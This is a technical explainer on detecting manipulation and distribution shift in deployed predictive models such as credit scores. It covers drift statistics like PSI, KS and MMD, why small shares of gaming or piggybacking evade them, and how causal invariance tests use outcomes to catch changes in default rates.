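# Detecting adversarial fragility in deployed predictive models: drift statistics, causal invariance tests and retraining

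## Deployed predictive models and the ways people manipulate them

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from recorded data. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, security companies to flag malware, and hospitals to estimate a patient's risk of illness. Some of the people who supply the data would prefer a different prediction, and some can get one by changing the inputs. Adversarial fragility is how easily such changes make a model's predictions wrong. Organisations monitor deployed models for signs of trouble and often respond by retraining them on newer data, but it is unclear whether the usual signs track fragility or whether retraining reduces it.

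### The life of a loan model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a predictive model's life into two stages, training and deployment. In training, an algorithm fits the model to past cases with known outcomes by minimising a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. In deployment, the model predicts the still-unknown outcomes of new cases.

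Credit scoring is a convenient example. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes a score that US Federal Reserve staff built to imitate commercial practice. They used about 300,000 credit records from June 2003, each with 312 summary features, such as the age of the person's oldest account. A stepwise procedure added features to the model until another would have improved it too little. A borrower counted as "bad" if any account fell 90 or more days behind between July 2003 and December 2004. The score is the person's percentile, from 0 to 100, so a quarter of people score 25 or less. A lender can set a cut-off and lend to applicants who score above it.

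That 18-month window makes the model hard to monitor. Machine-learning researchers call the true outcome a label, and the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label is the label delay. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts this delay at 12 to 36 months in credit scoring, against 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. Until the labels arrive, the lender is in what *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls a blind period, with only indirect evidence of unknown quality. Even the eventual label, default on a granted loan, is only a proxy for creditworthiness, as *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) points out, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

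*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows in a simulation how late labels can delay or prevent the detection of a model's decline. The precision of a classifier (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. An alarm set to respond to a drop of more than 5% went off soon after the decline began if labels arrived immediately, but several steps late (each about 1.7 days) if they took a week. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for the mental-health outcomes being predicted, the alarm never went off within the simulated period. Monitors that needed no labels gave no reliable signal either.

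The last stage is retraining. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators, describes how banks compare model outputs with real outcomes and watch for changes in clients, products and markets. When a model's performance differs meaningfully from expectations, banks "generally consider" adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The guidance is not binding and sets no numerical threshold, so each bank chooses its own retraining trigger, the rule for when to refit the model.

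### What can change in the data

Write X for an applicant's features and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for default. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

The factor P(X) describes who applies. The factor P(Y|X), which a loan model estimates, describes how often applicants with a given record default.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) unchanged. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students. More applicants now have short credit histories, but an applicant with any particular record is as likely to default as before. The model's average performance can still fall, because the new applicants may have records that were rare in the training data and that the model fits poorly.

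Label shift is a change in the overall rate of the outcome, P(Y), while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate from 5% to 10%, but defaulters as a group have the same mix of records as before, and so do repayers. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default for every record rise by a factor of (0.10/0.90) ÷ (0.05/0.95), or about 2.1. An applicant whose risk was 10% now has a risk of about 19%. Label shift therefore usually changes both P(X) and P(Y|X).

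*Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) connects the two definitions by treating the new population as a sample drawn from the old one with unequal weights. Weights that depend only on the features produce covariate shift, and weights that depend only on the outcome produce label shift. Until the labels arrive, it can be impossible to tell which shift has occurred. A rise in applicants with short histories might come from the advertising or from the recession, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. The lender needs outside knowledge, such as the date of the advertising campaign.

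From here on, concept drift means any change in P(Y|X). Label shift can cause it, but so can other events. For example, after a large employer closes, people in one town may default more often than their records would once have implied. Other papers define the term differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any change in the joint distribution, which includes covariate shift. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) lists "real drift" as a term for a change in P(Y|X), "virtual drift" or "data drift" for a change in P(X), and "concept shift" as some authors' term for any abrupt change.

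### Evasion, gaming and poisoning

The changes described so far happened without anyone trying to influence the model. People who do try to influence a deployed model often use evasion, which means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake web pages that criminals use to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to escape detection. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation algorithms common in the research literature.

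Gaming means changing one's features to get a better prediction without changing the outcome being predicted. It need not break any rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) imagine a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates with success at school, and parents who respond by buying an attic full of unread books. A borrower who pays off debts also changes their features, but this is not gaming if it makes them a safer risk.

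The unread books example has a real counterpart in credit scoring. An authorised user may spend on another person's credit card without being liable for the debt, and credit bureaus have generally copied the account's whole history onto the user's record, regardless of when the user joined. From 2007, companies sold this effect as "piggybacking". For a fee, a company arranged for a stranger with a good account to add the customer as an authorised user, which put years of punctual payments on the customer's record. The customer received neither a card nor the account number.

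To estimate how much a purchased account could raise a credit score, Avery and colleagues added one simulated account to each of 232,467 credit records, with an opening date in 1987, a $15,000 limit and a spotless history. Scores rose by 6.9 points on average. Among people whose oldest account was less than two years old, they rose by 22.4 points from a mean of 37.9. More than a quarter of the 56,000 subprime borrowers moved into the near-prime range. The researchers chose an unusually good account to find the maximum benefit, so a typical purchase would probably have raised scores less.

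Piggybacking changes both factors of the joint distribution, P(X) and P(Y|X). P(X) changes because more applicants have old, spotless accounts. P(Y|X) changes if the applicants who buy a record default at a different rate from those who already had it. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have a certain record and 4% of them default. If another 250 people pay to acquire the same record and 20% of them default, the default rate among all 1,250 is 7.2%. The record now corresponds to a higher default rate, although no individual has become less likely to repay. Gaming can therefore produce concept drift with no change in the wider economy.

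Poisoning means placing misleading examples in a model's future training data. Operators of industrial plants use detectors that flag cyberattacks from unusual sensor readings, and they often retrain them on recent operating data because normal readings change over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during the training period, so that the retrained detector later classifies a real attack as normal. An attacker may also want to trigger the retraining. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) warn in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* that injected data can imitate concept drift and force a system to adapt to a change that hasn't happened.

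### Fragility, manipulation and harm

Discussions of monitoring often conflate fragility, manipulation and harm, which can occur separately. Fragility is a property of the model that exists even if nobody has exploited it. Manipulation is the act of exploiting it. Harm is a rise in the model's expected loss beyond a tolerance its owner has stated.

The usual measure of a model f is its expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where ℓ is the loss on one case and the average runs over the population. A model can do well on this measure and still perform arbitrarily badly on particular inputs, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) observes. Fragility calls for a worst case instead. A suitable definition for records in a table follows from the attack model of Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility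 Awareness*:

Fragility of f = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), Y) ], with the maximum over all x′ in F(X, Y) for which c(X, x′) ≤ ε

Here F(X, Y) is the set of records the person could feasibly present, c(X, x′) is the cost of turning the true record X into x′, and ε is the person's budget. The formula replaces each record with the most damaging one its owner could present within that budget, then averages the loss.

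Research on images usually limits the attacker to changes that a human would not notice. Kireev and colleagues argue that this limit makes little sense for tabular data. Nobody can say whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is imperceptible in a payment record, but the switch costs money. Attacks also differ in value, since a fraudulent payment of $2,000 brings in more than one of $200, so they also model an adversary who attacks only when the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands attackers with higher costs.

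The set F needs equal care. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack algorithm put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical field. *FraudBench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, does not count a record as a realistic attack if it breaks domain rules. Even valid records can be unrealistic. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) notes that its simulated attacks do not fully capture the incentives and identity checks that shape real borrower fraud. A fragility estimate will therefore be too high if F includes impossible moves and too low if it omits real ones such as piggybacking.

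Monitoring alone cannot estimate the worst-case loss. Suppose a lender measures loss as the share of would-be defaulters it accepts. If its model rejects 90 of 100 such applicants, the ordinary loss is 10%. If 40 of those 90 could get past the cut-off by spending less than $1,000 each, the worst-case loss at that budget is 50%. As long as nobody spends the money, the lender's records remain consistent with a 10% loss.

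A monitor that tracks only traffic uses the submitted records, the model's predictions for them and, eventually, the outcomes. Fragility also depends on the model's predictions for records that nobody has submitted and on the price of turning one record into another. Two models with the same predictions for every record in the traffic produce identical readings on any such monitor, even if a trivial change to a record would flip the predictions of only one of them. If the price of piggybacking falls, the model becomes more fragile even though the traffic is the same. The traffic changes only when people start to buy, and a monitor may then register the exploitation. To find fragility before that point, the owner has to generate altered records and check the model's predictions for them.

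Harm also needs to be measured separately. In *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) define model drift as a difference in the model's expected loss between the old and new distributions, and they stress that some shifts cause no significant difference. If applicants who repay and were already far above the cut-off become richer, no decision changes and retraining may waste money. A recession can do great harm without any manipulation, and manipulation can be harmless, for instance when a piggybacker would have repaid anyway.

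The choice of loss also affects whether harm is visible. Lenders often track the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* warns that this kind of measure can stay stable while the underlying probabilities change. In the recession example, every applicant's odds of default roughly doubled, which left their ranking unchanged. A lender that set interest rates from the old probabilities would still lose money.

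### Which signal should start retraining?

The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) sorts monitors for concept drift into those that track a model's error rate and those that compare data distributions. Measuring an error rate requires labels, so a lender in a blind period has to rely largely on comparing distributions.

A drift statistic measures how far recent data differ from reference data, usually without using outcomes. A lender might compute one every month for the age of applicants' oldest accounts and investigate when it crosses a threshold.

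An invariance test is a statistical test of whether an outcome's distribution, given a chosen set of features, is the same across environments. Environments are periods, places or groups whose data may have arisen under different conditions. Ideally, the features are the outcome's causal parents, the variables that directly cause it, because the outcome's relation to them should stay the same when other parts of the system change.

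If piggybacking became widespread, a drift statistic could detect the surge in old accounts within weeks, but an advertising campaign aimed at older customers might produce the same reading. An invariance test that included account age among its features could detect that people with the same records were defaulting more often, though only once enough of them had defaulted. Retraining at that point might reduce the weight the model gives to account age. Retraining after the advertising campaign might achieve nothing, and retraining after a poisoning attack could make the model learn from the attacker's data. Operators therefore have to decide which of the two signals, if either, should trigger retraining.

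## What drift statistics measure and what they miss

A lender that must wait a year or more for outcomes can still examine this month's applications. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes statistics of a model's inputs and predictions as a common proxy for its performance when labels are scarce. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks use these statistics to check a credit model before the outcome period ends.

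### Reference windows

A drift statistic compares an older set of records, the reference window, with a newer set, the recent window. The reference window is often the lender's training data, and the recent window might be the last month's applications. The result depends partly on the choice of windows. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of a variable whose mean rises from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If an analyst splits the record at the midpoint, each window mixes several populations, and the two windows' means differ by only about 5. A split near one end represents the population at that end well but the population at the other end poorly.

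The choice of reference period matters when manipulation is gradual. If the share of applicants with purchased accounts grows by one percentage point a month, a lender that compares each month with the previous one will never see a difference of more than about a point. Comparing with a fixed starting month would show a 12-point difference after a year, but it would also pick up every harmless change in the customer base since then.

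### The population stability index

The most widely used drift statistic in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). For a continuous feature such as the age of the oldest account, Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* instructs the analyst to sort the reference records and divide them into bins of about 10% each, keeping tied values together. The analyst then finds the share of recent records in each of those bins. If q_j is the reference share of bin j and p_j is the recent share,

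PSI = Σ (p_j − q_j) × ln(p_j / q_j)

A bin contributes nothing if its share stays the same and a positive amount if its share rises or falls.

Suppose a yes/no feature, such as whether the applicant is an authorised user on someone else's card, moves from 50% yes to 75% yes. The "yes" bin contributes 0.25 × ln(1.5) = 0.1014, and the "no" bin contributes −0.25 × ln(0.5) = 0.1733. The PSI is therefore about 0.275, just above the usual alert level of 0.25.

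In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace that level to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, the earliest reference to the PSI they found. In Lewis's example, a bank takes no action if the PSI is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is higher. Potgieter and colleagues call these constants arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to a defined size of shift or to sampling error. Singh (2026) uses a different threshold, 0.2, in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* and describes it as the standard industry setting.

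A large relative change in a rare category can produce a PSI well below these levels. If the share of applicants with a suspicious kind of record rises from 1% to 5%, the PSI for that yes/no feature is only 0.066. A new category makes the PSI infinite even if only one applicant belongs to it, because its reference share is zero.

Binned statistics also miss movement within a bin. This is harmless if the model uses the same bins, because an applicant who moves within a bin keeps the same score. Du Pisanie and colleagues still recommend monitoring the raw values too, as an early sign that applicants are drifting towards a bin boundary. They also warn against monitoring only the average predicted risk, since changes in two features can cancel out.

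### Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Jensen-Shannon

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Let F_ref(x) be the share of reference records with a value of x or less, and F_new(x) the same share for recent records. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

If 30% of reference applicants and 22% of recent ones have no account older than five years, the gap at five years is 0.08. D is the largest such gap at any age. The test converts D into a p-value, the probability of a D at least that large if both windows came from the same distribution. Analysts often raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

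A lender that tests 14 independent features at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Klaise and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of features. The KS test also requires values that can be ranked, so it does not suit a feature such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch.

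Jensen-Shannon divergence works for unordered categories and stays finite when a new one appears. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_j ln(p_j / q_j), which is the average log ratio between two distributions' probabilities, weighted by the first. The PSI is the sum KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). Jensen-Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

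JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Any category that appears in P or Q also appears in M, so the formula never divides by zero. The result lies between 0 and ln 2 (about 0.69). Some software returns the square root instead, so a threshold set for one version does not work for the other.

### Tests on all the features at once

Klaise and colleagues point out that single-feature metrics do not capture correlations between features. For example, fraudsters might pair high incomes with very young applicants while the overall distributions of income and age hardly change. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such combinations because it compares whole records.

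MMD requires a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two records. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), who apply the test to malware in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, use k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), which equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between records. If X and X′ are random reference records and Z and Z′ are random recent ones, then

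MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] − 2 E[k(X, Z)]

If the two windows have the same distribution, records are as similar across windows as within them, and MMD is zero. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the analyst runs a permutation test, which pools the records, splits them at random into two new windows and recomputes MMD, perhaps 100 times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records, so Singh compares each batch with only 2,000 of the reference records.

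In the classifier two-sample test, the analyst labels every record "reference" or "recent", trains a classifier on some of them to tell the two apart, and measures its AUROC on the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. Singh uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and raises an alarm at 0.6. The test is also called "adversarial validation", although it involves no adversary. It can only detect differences that the chosen classifier can learn.

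These statistics have different scales. The table gives their values for the change from 50/50 to 75/25, ignoring sampling error.

| Statistic | Value | Example of an alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.275 | above 0.25 |
| KS distance | 0.25 | p-value below 5% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.034 | chosen by the user |
| MMD² (with σ = 1) | 0.079 | permutation p-value below 5% |
| Classifier AUROC | 0.625 | 0.6 or more |

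### Significance depends on sample size

For two large windows of n records each, the KS distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.358 × √(2/n)

The critical distance is 0.061 with 1,000 records in each window and 0.002 with a million. The same small change can therefore be insignificant at a small lender and highly significant at a large one, even if it affects both lenders' models equally.

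Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers. The development sample was 50% male, and the current customers are 50.5% male. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it rejects stability at any usual significance level, although few practitioners would consider the change important. A bank that rescores its existing customers every month may have millions of records, and nearly any difference will then be statistically significant.

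Fixed PSI thresholds also fail to account for sample size. When nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, where n is the number of records and the degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of bins. With ten bins, the 5% critical value of the PSI is therefore about 16.9/n, which is 0.34 for 50 records and 0.017 for 1,000. The customary threshold of 0.25 is within the range of ordinary chance variation for 50 records, but about 15 times the critical value for 1,000. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with ten equal categories and no change, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 borrowers, but almost never in samples of 200.

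To remedy this, Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the change exceeds a tolerance, rather than whether there is any change. But the tolerance they recommend is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In their example with 10,000 borrowers and 20 categories, a shift of about 15 borrowers per category, or 0.15 percentage points, is enough to leave the "acceptable" zone. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a measure of effect size that does not depend on the number of records. In the example of male customers it is 0.01, well below their proposed alarm level of 0.1. This measure avoids alarms about trivial changes in large samples, but the alarm level is still unrelated to the lender's losses.

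### A small share of manipulated cases barely moves the statistics

Suppose a share e of recent traffic is manipulated and the rest has the same distribution as the reference data. If F_man is the cumulative distribution of the manipulated cases, then

F_new(x) = (1 − e) × F_ref(x) + e × F_man(x)

Subtracting F_ref(x) from both sides gives

F_new(x) − F_ref(x) = e × [F_man(x) − F_ref(x)]

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the KS distance between the underlying distributions is at most e. It equals e only if the manipulated cases do not overlap with the ordinary ones, for example if every manipulated case has an older account than any ordinary applicant.

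This distance reaches the critical value only if e is at least 1.358 × √(2/n), so n must be at least about 3.69/e². If e is 0.5%, each window needs roughly 148,000 records. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product. At 10,000 a month, filling one window would take about 15 months. Even then, detection would be far from certain, because random variation could push the measured distance below the critical value.

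Manipulated cases are rarely so distinct, because people buy accounts that resemble a good borrower's. If the largest difference between F_man and F_ref is 0.5 instead of 1, the required window is four times as large, about 590,000 records.

The other statistics have similar limits. In a classifier test, the underlying AUROC can be at most 0.5 + e/2, because the unmanipulated recent records are indistinguishable from the reference records. Apart from chance fluctuations, it can therefore reach an alarm level of 0.6 only if at least 20% of traffic is manipulated. Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed e × ln 2, which is 0.0035 when e is 0.5%. The PSI has no such general limit, because a new category can make it infinite. But with ten equal bins and all the manipulated cases in one of them, the PSI is only 0.0002 when e is 0.5% and does not reach 0.25 until e is about 21%.

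A lender can reduce the dilution by testing groups of applicants separately. Suppose all the manipulation occurs among applicants with short credit histories, who make up 5% of traffic, so that 10% of this group is manipulated. If the manipulated cases are perfectly distinct within the group, a lender that tests only this group needs about 370 records from it in each window, or 7,400 applicants overall. If the lender doesn't know which group to examine and tests 100 groups with a Bonferroni correction, it needs about 830 records from the affected group, or 16,600 applicants overall. That is still far fewer than the 148,000 it needs when it pools all the traffic. Dilution is therefore less severe when manipulators have something in common that the lender can use to separate them.

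### Inputs alone cannot reveal a change confined to P(Y|X)

More data can overcome dilution, but it cannot help if P(X) stays exactly the same while P(Y|X) changes. Any statistic that uses only unlabelled records then has the same distribution before and after the change. It crosses any threshold the lender sets equally often before and after, so an alarm gives no information about whether P(Y|X) has changed.

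The same is true of the model's own scores and stated confidence, which depend only on the inputs as long as the model is fixed. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves that no way of pooling estimates of a stock-ranking model's error on each prediction can detect such a change better than chance. The theorem requires the joint distribution of the inputs to stay the same. If each feature keeps its own distribution but the correlations between features change, a test on whole records may still find a difference. Experimental results are consistent with the theory. In one experiment in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, every label-free metric showed exactly zero change.

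Manipulation can produce this situation. Suppose 1,000 applicants a month have a certain spotless record and 4% of them default. Then 250 of them leave for a competitor, and 250 people with a default rate of 20% buy the same record. The lender still receives 1,000 such applications, so its drift statistics for these applicants stay the same, but the expected number of defaults doubles from 40 to 80. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* states that unsupervised methods cannot detect this type of evasion, in which fraud patterns change while P(X) does not.

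Such exact replacement is probably rare. More often, P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that this combined change can be detected without labels. However, a drift statistic responds only to the change in P(X). If 300 people buy the record instead of 250, all 300 applications are risky, but the drift statistic reflects only the 50 extra ones.

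Additional assumptions can make label-free monitoring more informative. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives causal knowledge about what drives the changes as an example. A lender could also assume that P(Y|X) has stayed the same and estimate its current loss by reweighting old labelled cases to match recent applicants. But gaming often violates that assumption by changing the risk associated with the same record.

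Labels do not solve the problem either if the lender keeps using the same kind of test. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard two-sample tests cannot directly test a conditional distribution such as P(Y|X). They can compare the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, but this distribution also changes when an advertising campaign brings in different applicants.

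### Harm depends on the model's mistakes

Even when a drift statistic correctly detects a change in P(X), its size may be a poor guide to how much harm the change does. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When to Trust a PFN*, a paper on tabular foundation models. These models are pre-trained on millions of synthetic datasets and can make predictions for a new table without further training.

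Let M be the set of all pairs of inputs and outcomes (x, y) that a fixed model gets wrong. The model's accuracy is one minus the probability of M, so if P₀ is the old distribution and P₁ is the new one,

Drop in accuracy = P₁(M) − P₀(M)

Nguyen and colleagues write this as an average over the old data:

Drop in accuracy = E₀[(r − 1) × ℓ]

Here r is the ratio of the new probability of a case to its old probability, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Cases that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much more or less common they become. Accuracy falls only if the cases the model gets wrong, taken together, become more common.

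A drift statistic can have the same value whether or not a model's error rate changes. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. If 10% of the traffic moves from one group of applicants whom the model always classifies correctly to another such group, the error rate stays at 10%. If the same amount of traffic moves from applicants it classifies correctly to applicants it misclassifies, the error rate doubles to 20%. Accuracy may even improve if traffic moves away from the applicants it misclassifies.

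A label-free statistic cannot distinguish these months because whether an approved applicant belongs to M depends on whether that person later defaults. The statistic can measure how many more applicants have a certain record, but not how many of them the model has misjudged.

A model's accuracy cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of inputs and outcomes, because that distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. (Nguyen and colleagues prove a looser limit of twice the distance.) But the distance between the old and new P(X) can be zero while accuracy falls sharply, if only P(Y|X) changes.

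Evasion comes close to causing the largest fall in accuracy possible for a given amount of drift. Suppose successful evaders make up a share e of traffic and the rest is unchanged. The model misclassifies every evader, so with an initial error rate of 10%, accuracy falls by 0.9 × e, while the total variation distance is at most e. An advertising campaign might change a fifth of the traffic without adding any errors. A lender that investigated the largest drift readings first would examine the campaign before a smaller amount of evasion.

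The formula also holds for losses other than simple errors, with ℓ as the loss for each case. This matters to a lender because approving someone who defaults usually costs more than refusing someone who would have repaid. Few cases then have a loss of exactly zero, but the harm still depends on whether the data shifts towards cases with high loss. Nguyen and colleagues build a monitor designed to respond specifically to harmful shifts, but they exclude changes in P(Y|X) and adversarial inputs from its scope.

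### Broken data pipelines

Drift statistics are much better at catching faults in the data pipeline. Suppose that after a software update, the system records annual income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, or replaces every missing value with zero. Such a fault often affects most or all records, so there are few normal records to dilute the signal, and a few dozen applications may be enough to trigger a clear alarm. The lender can then correct the fault that day instead of discovering it through defaults a year or more later.

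The statistics are also easy to compute. For a monthly PSI, a lender needs only the ten reference shares for each feature and a count of the new records in each bin. It doesn't need outcomes or access to the model's internals, and the same calculation works for features and scores. The main exception is very small batches, where the PSI often gives false alarms.

A drift alarm does not show what caused the drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every record. The applicants are no riskier than before, but the model now rates some of them as high-risk. A drift statistic can detect the extra enquiries immediately, but someone has to find out where they came from before deciding whether to repair the feature,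 retrain the model or change nothing.

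## How causal invariance tests work and what they assume

Invariance tests use outcomes, so they can detect changes in P(Y|X) that drift statistics miss. A lender can use one to check whether people with the same features repay as often in one period, place or group as in another. The meaning of a positive result depends on which features the lender holds fixed, and much of the theory concerns that choice.

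### The hypothesis

Let S be a set of features and X_S their values. For any two environments e and f, the hypothesis is

P_e(Y | X_S = x) = P_f(Y | X_S = x)

for every value x that occurs in both. In other words, once the lender knows an applicant's features in S, knowing the environment does not help to predict repayment. The features themselves may become more or less common. S can contain one feature, all of them or none. If it is empty, the hypothesis is that the overall repayment rate is the same everywhere. A violation is a difference that contradicts the hypothesis.

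The hypothesis covers only values that occur in both environments, so it can leave out people who manipulate the model. If evaders submit a kind of record that nobody has submitted before, the lender has no earlier repayment rate to compare with theirs.

### Three changes from the same starting point

Suppose 500 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have an old account on their credit record, and 90% of them repay. Of the other 500, 70% repay. The old account is a proxy, a feature that correlates with repayment without causing it. After one of three changes, the lender compares these applicants with another 1,000.

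Case A is honest growth. Now 750 applicants have an old account and still repay at 90%, while the other 250 repay at 70%.

Case B is gaming. The mix of applicants is the same as at the start, but 250 of those without an old account have bought one. Those 250 still repay at 70%, so the repayment rate among all 750 holders of old accounts is (450 + 175) / 750, or 83.3%.

Case C combines the same gaming with a change of customers. While 250 people buy old accounts, 250 honest holders leave for a competitor and 250 people without an old account arrive. The split between holders and non-holders is again 500 to 500, but holders now repay at (225 + 175) / 500, or 80%.

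To test the hypothesis for the old account, the lender compares the holders' repayment rates before and after. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of holders, and p the rate in both groups combined, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | Start | A: honest growth | B: gaming | C: gaming and new customers |
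|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with an old account | 500 | 750 | 750 | 500 |
| PSI against the start | – | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Holders' repayment rate | 90% | 90% | 83.3% | 80% |
| z for holders | – | 0 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| All applicants' repayment rate | 80% | 85% | 80% | 75% |

The population stability index has the same value for honest growth as for gaming, and it is zero in case C, where repayment among account holders falls most. The invariance test separates case A from the other two. The overall repayment rate would be a poor substitute for the test because it stays at 80% in case B, where buying an account changes nobody's behaviour. If the lender approves only people with old accounts, its defaults still rise from 50 to 125 in that case.

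These are cases of extreme gaming, since a third to a half of the holders bought their accounts. If buyers made up only 5% of holders, the repayment rate would fall from 90% to 89%. The lender would then need outcomes for about 7,200 holders in each period for the expected z to reach 1.96, and would still miss the change about half the time. Dilution therefore weakens invariance tests as well as drift statistics.

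### Invariant causal prediction

A causal model describes each variable as a function of its direct causes, or parents, and random noise. An intervention changes the function for one or more variables and leaves the others alone. Therefore, if nobody intervenes on the outcome itself, its distribution given all its parents stays the same, whatever happens to the other variables. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from this property. The distribution may change when conditioned on a set that leaves out some of the parents or includes effects of the outcome.

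Suppose repayment in the example depends only on whether the applicant has a steady income, and that 95% of people with one repay, against 45% of people without. Of those with an old account, 90% have a steady income, compared with 50% of the others, which produces the repayment rates of 90% and 70%. If the people who buy accounts are typical of those without one, half of them have a steady income. In all three groups, applicants with a steady income repay at 95% and the rest at 45%. The hypothesis therefore holds for income even where it fails for the old account.

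A lender that does not know the cause of repayment can run this argument in reverse, with a method called invariant causal prediction:

1. Test the hypothesis for every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. Keep the sets that the tests do not reject.
3. Report the features that belong to every set kept.

Two features give four possible sets. This example uses the starting group and case C as the two environments and ignores sampling error apart from the significance threshold. The test rejects the empty set, because the overall rate fell from 80% to 75% (z = 2.7), and it also rejects the old account alone. It accepts income alone and income together with the old account, since the account adds nothing once income is known. Income is the only feature in both accepted sets, so the method reports it as a cause.

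The method reports nothing in the other two cases. In case B the overall rate does not change, so the test accepts the empty set. In case A the test accepts the old account alone and income alone, and these two sets have no feature in common. The method can identify a cause only if the environments differ in ways that rule out the alternatives. With a single environment, it can report a cause only through a testing error.

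Peters and colleagues prove that, with a valid test at the 5% level, the probability of reporting any false cause is at most 5%. The true set of parents is one of the sets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test accepts it, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only true parents. The guarantee depends only on the test of the true set, so it needs no correction for the number of sets tested. The method may still miss some or all of the causes.

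In simulations across 100 settings, Peters and colleagues found that invariant prediction kept its error rate at or below 5%, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. But its caution made it less successful at recovering the exact set of causes. It was the best method at this in 23 settings, compared with 54 for a competitor called LiNGAM.

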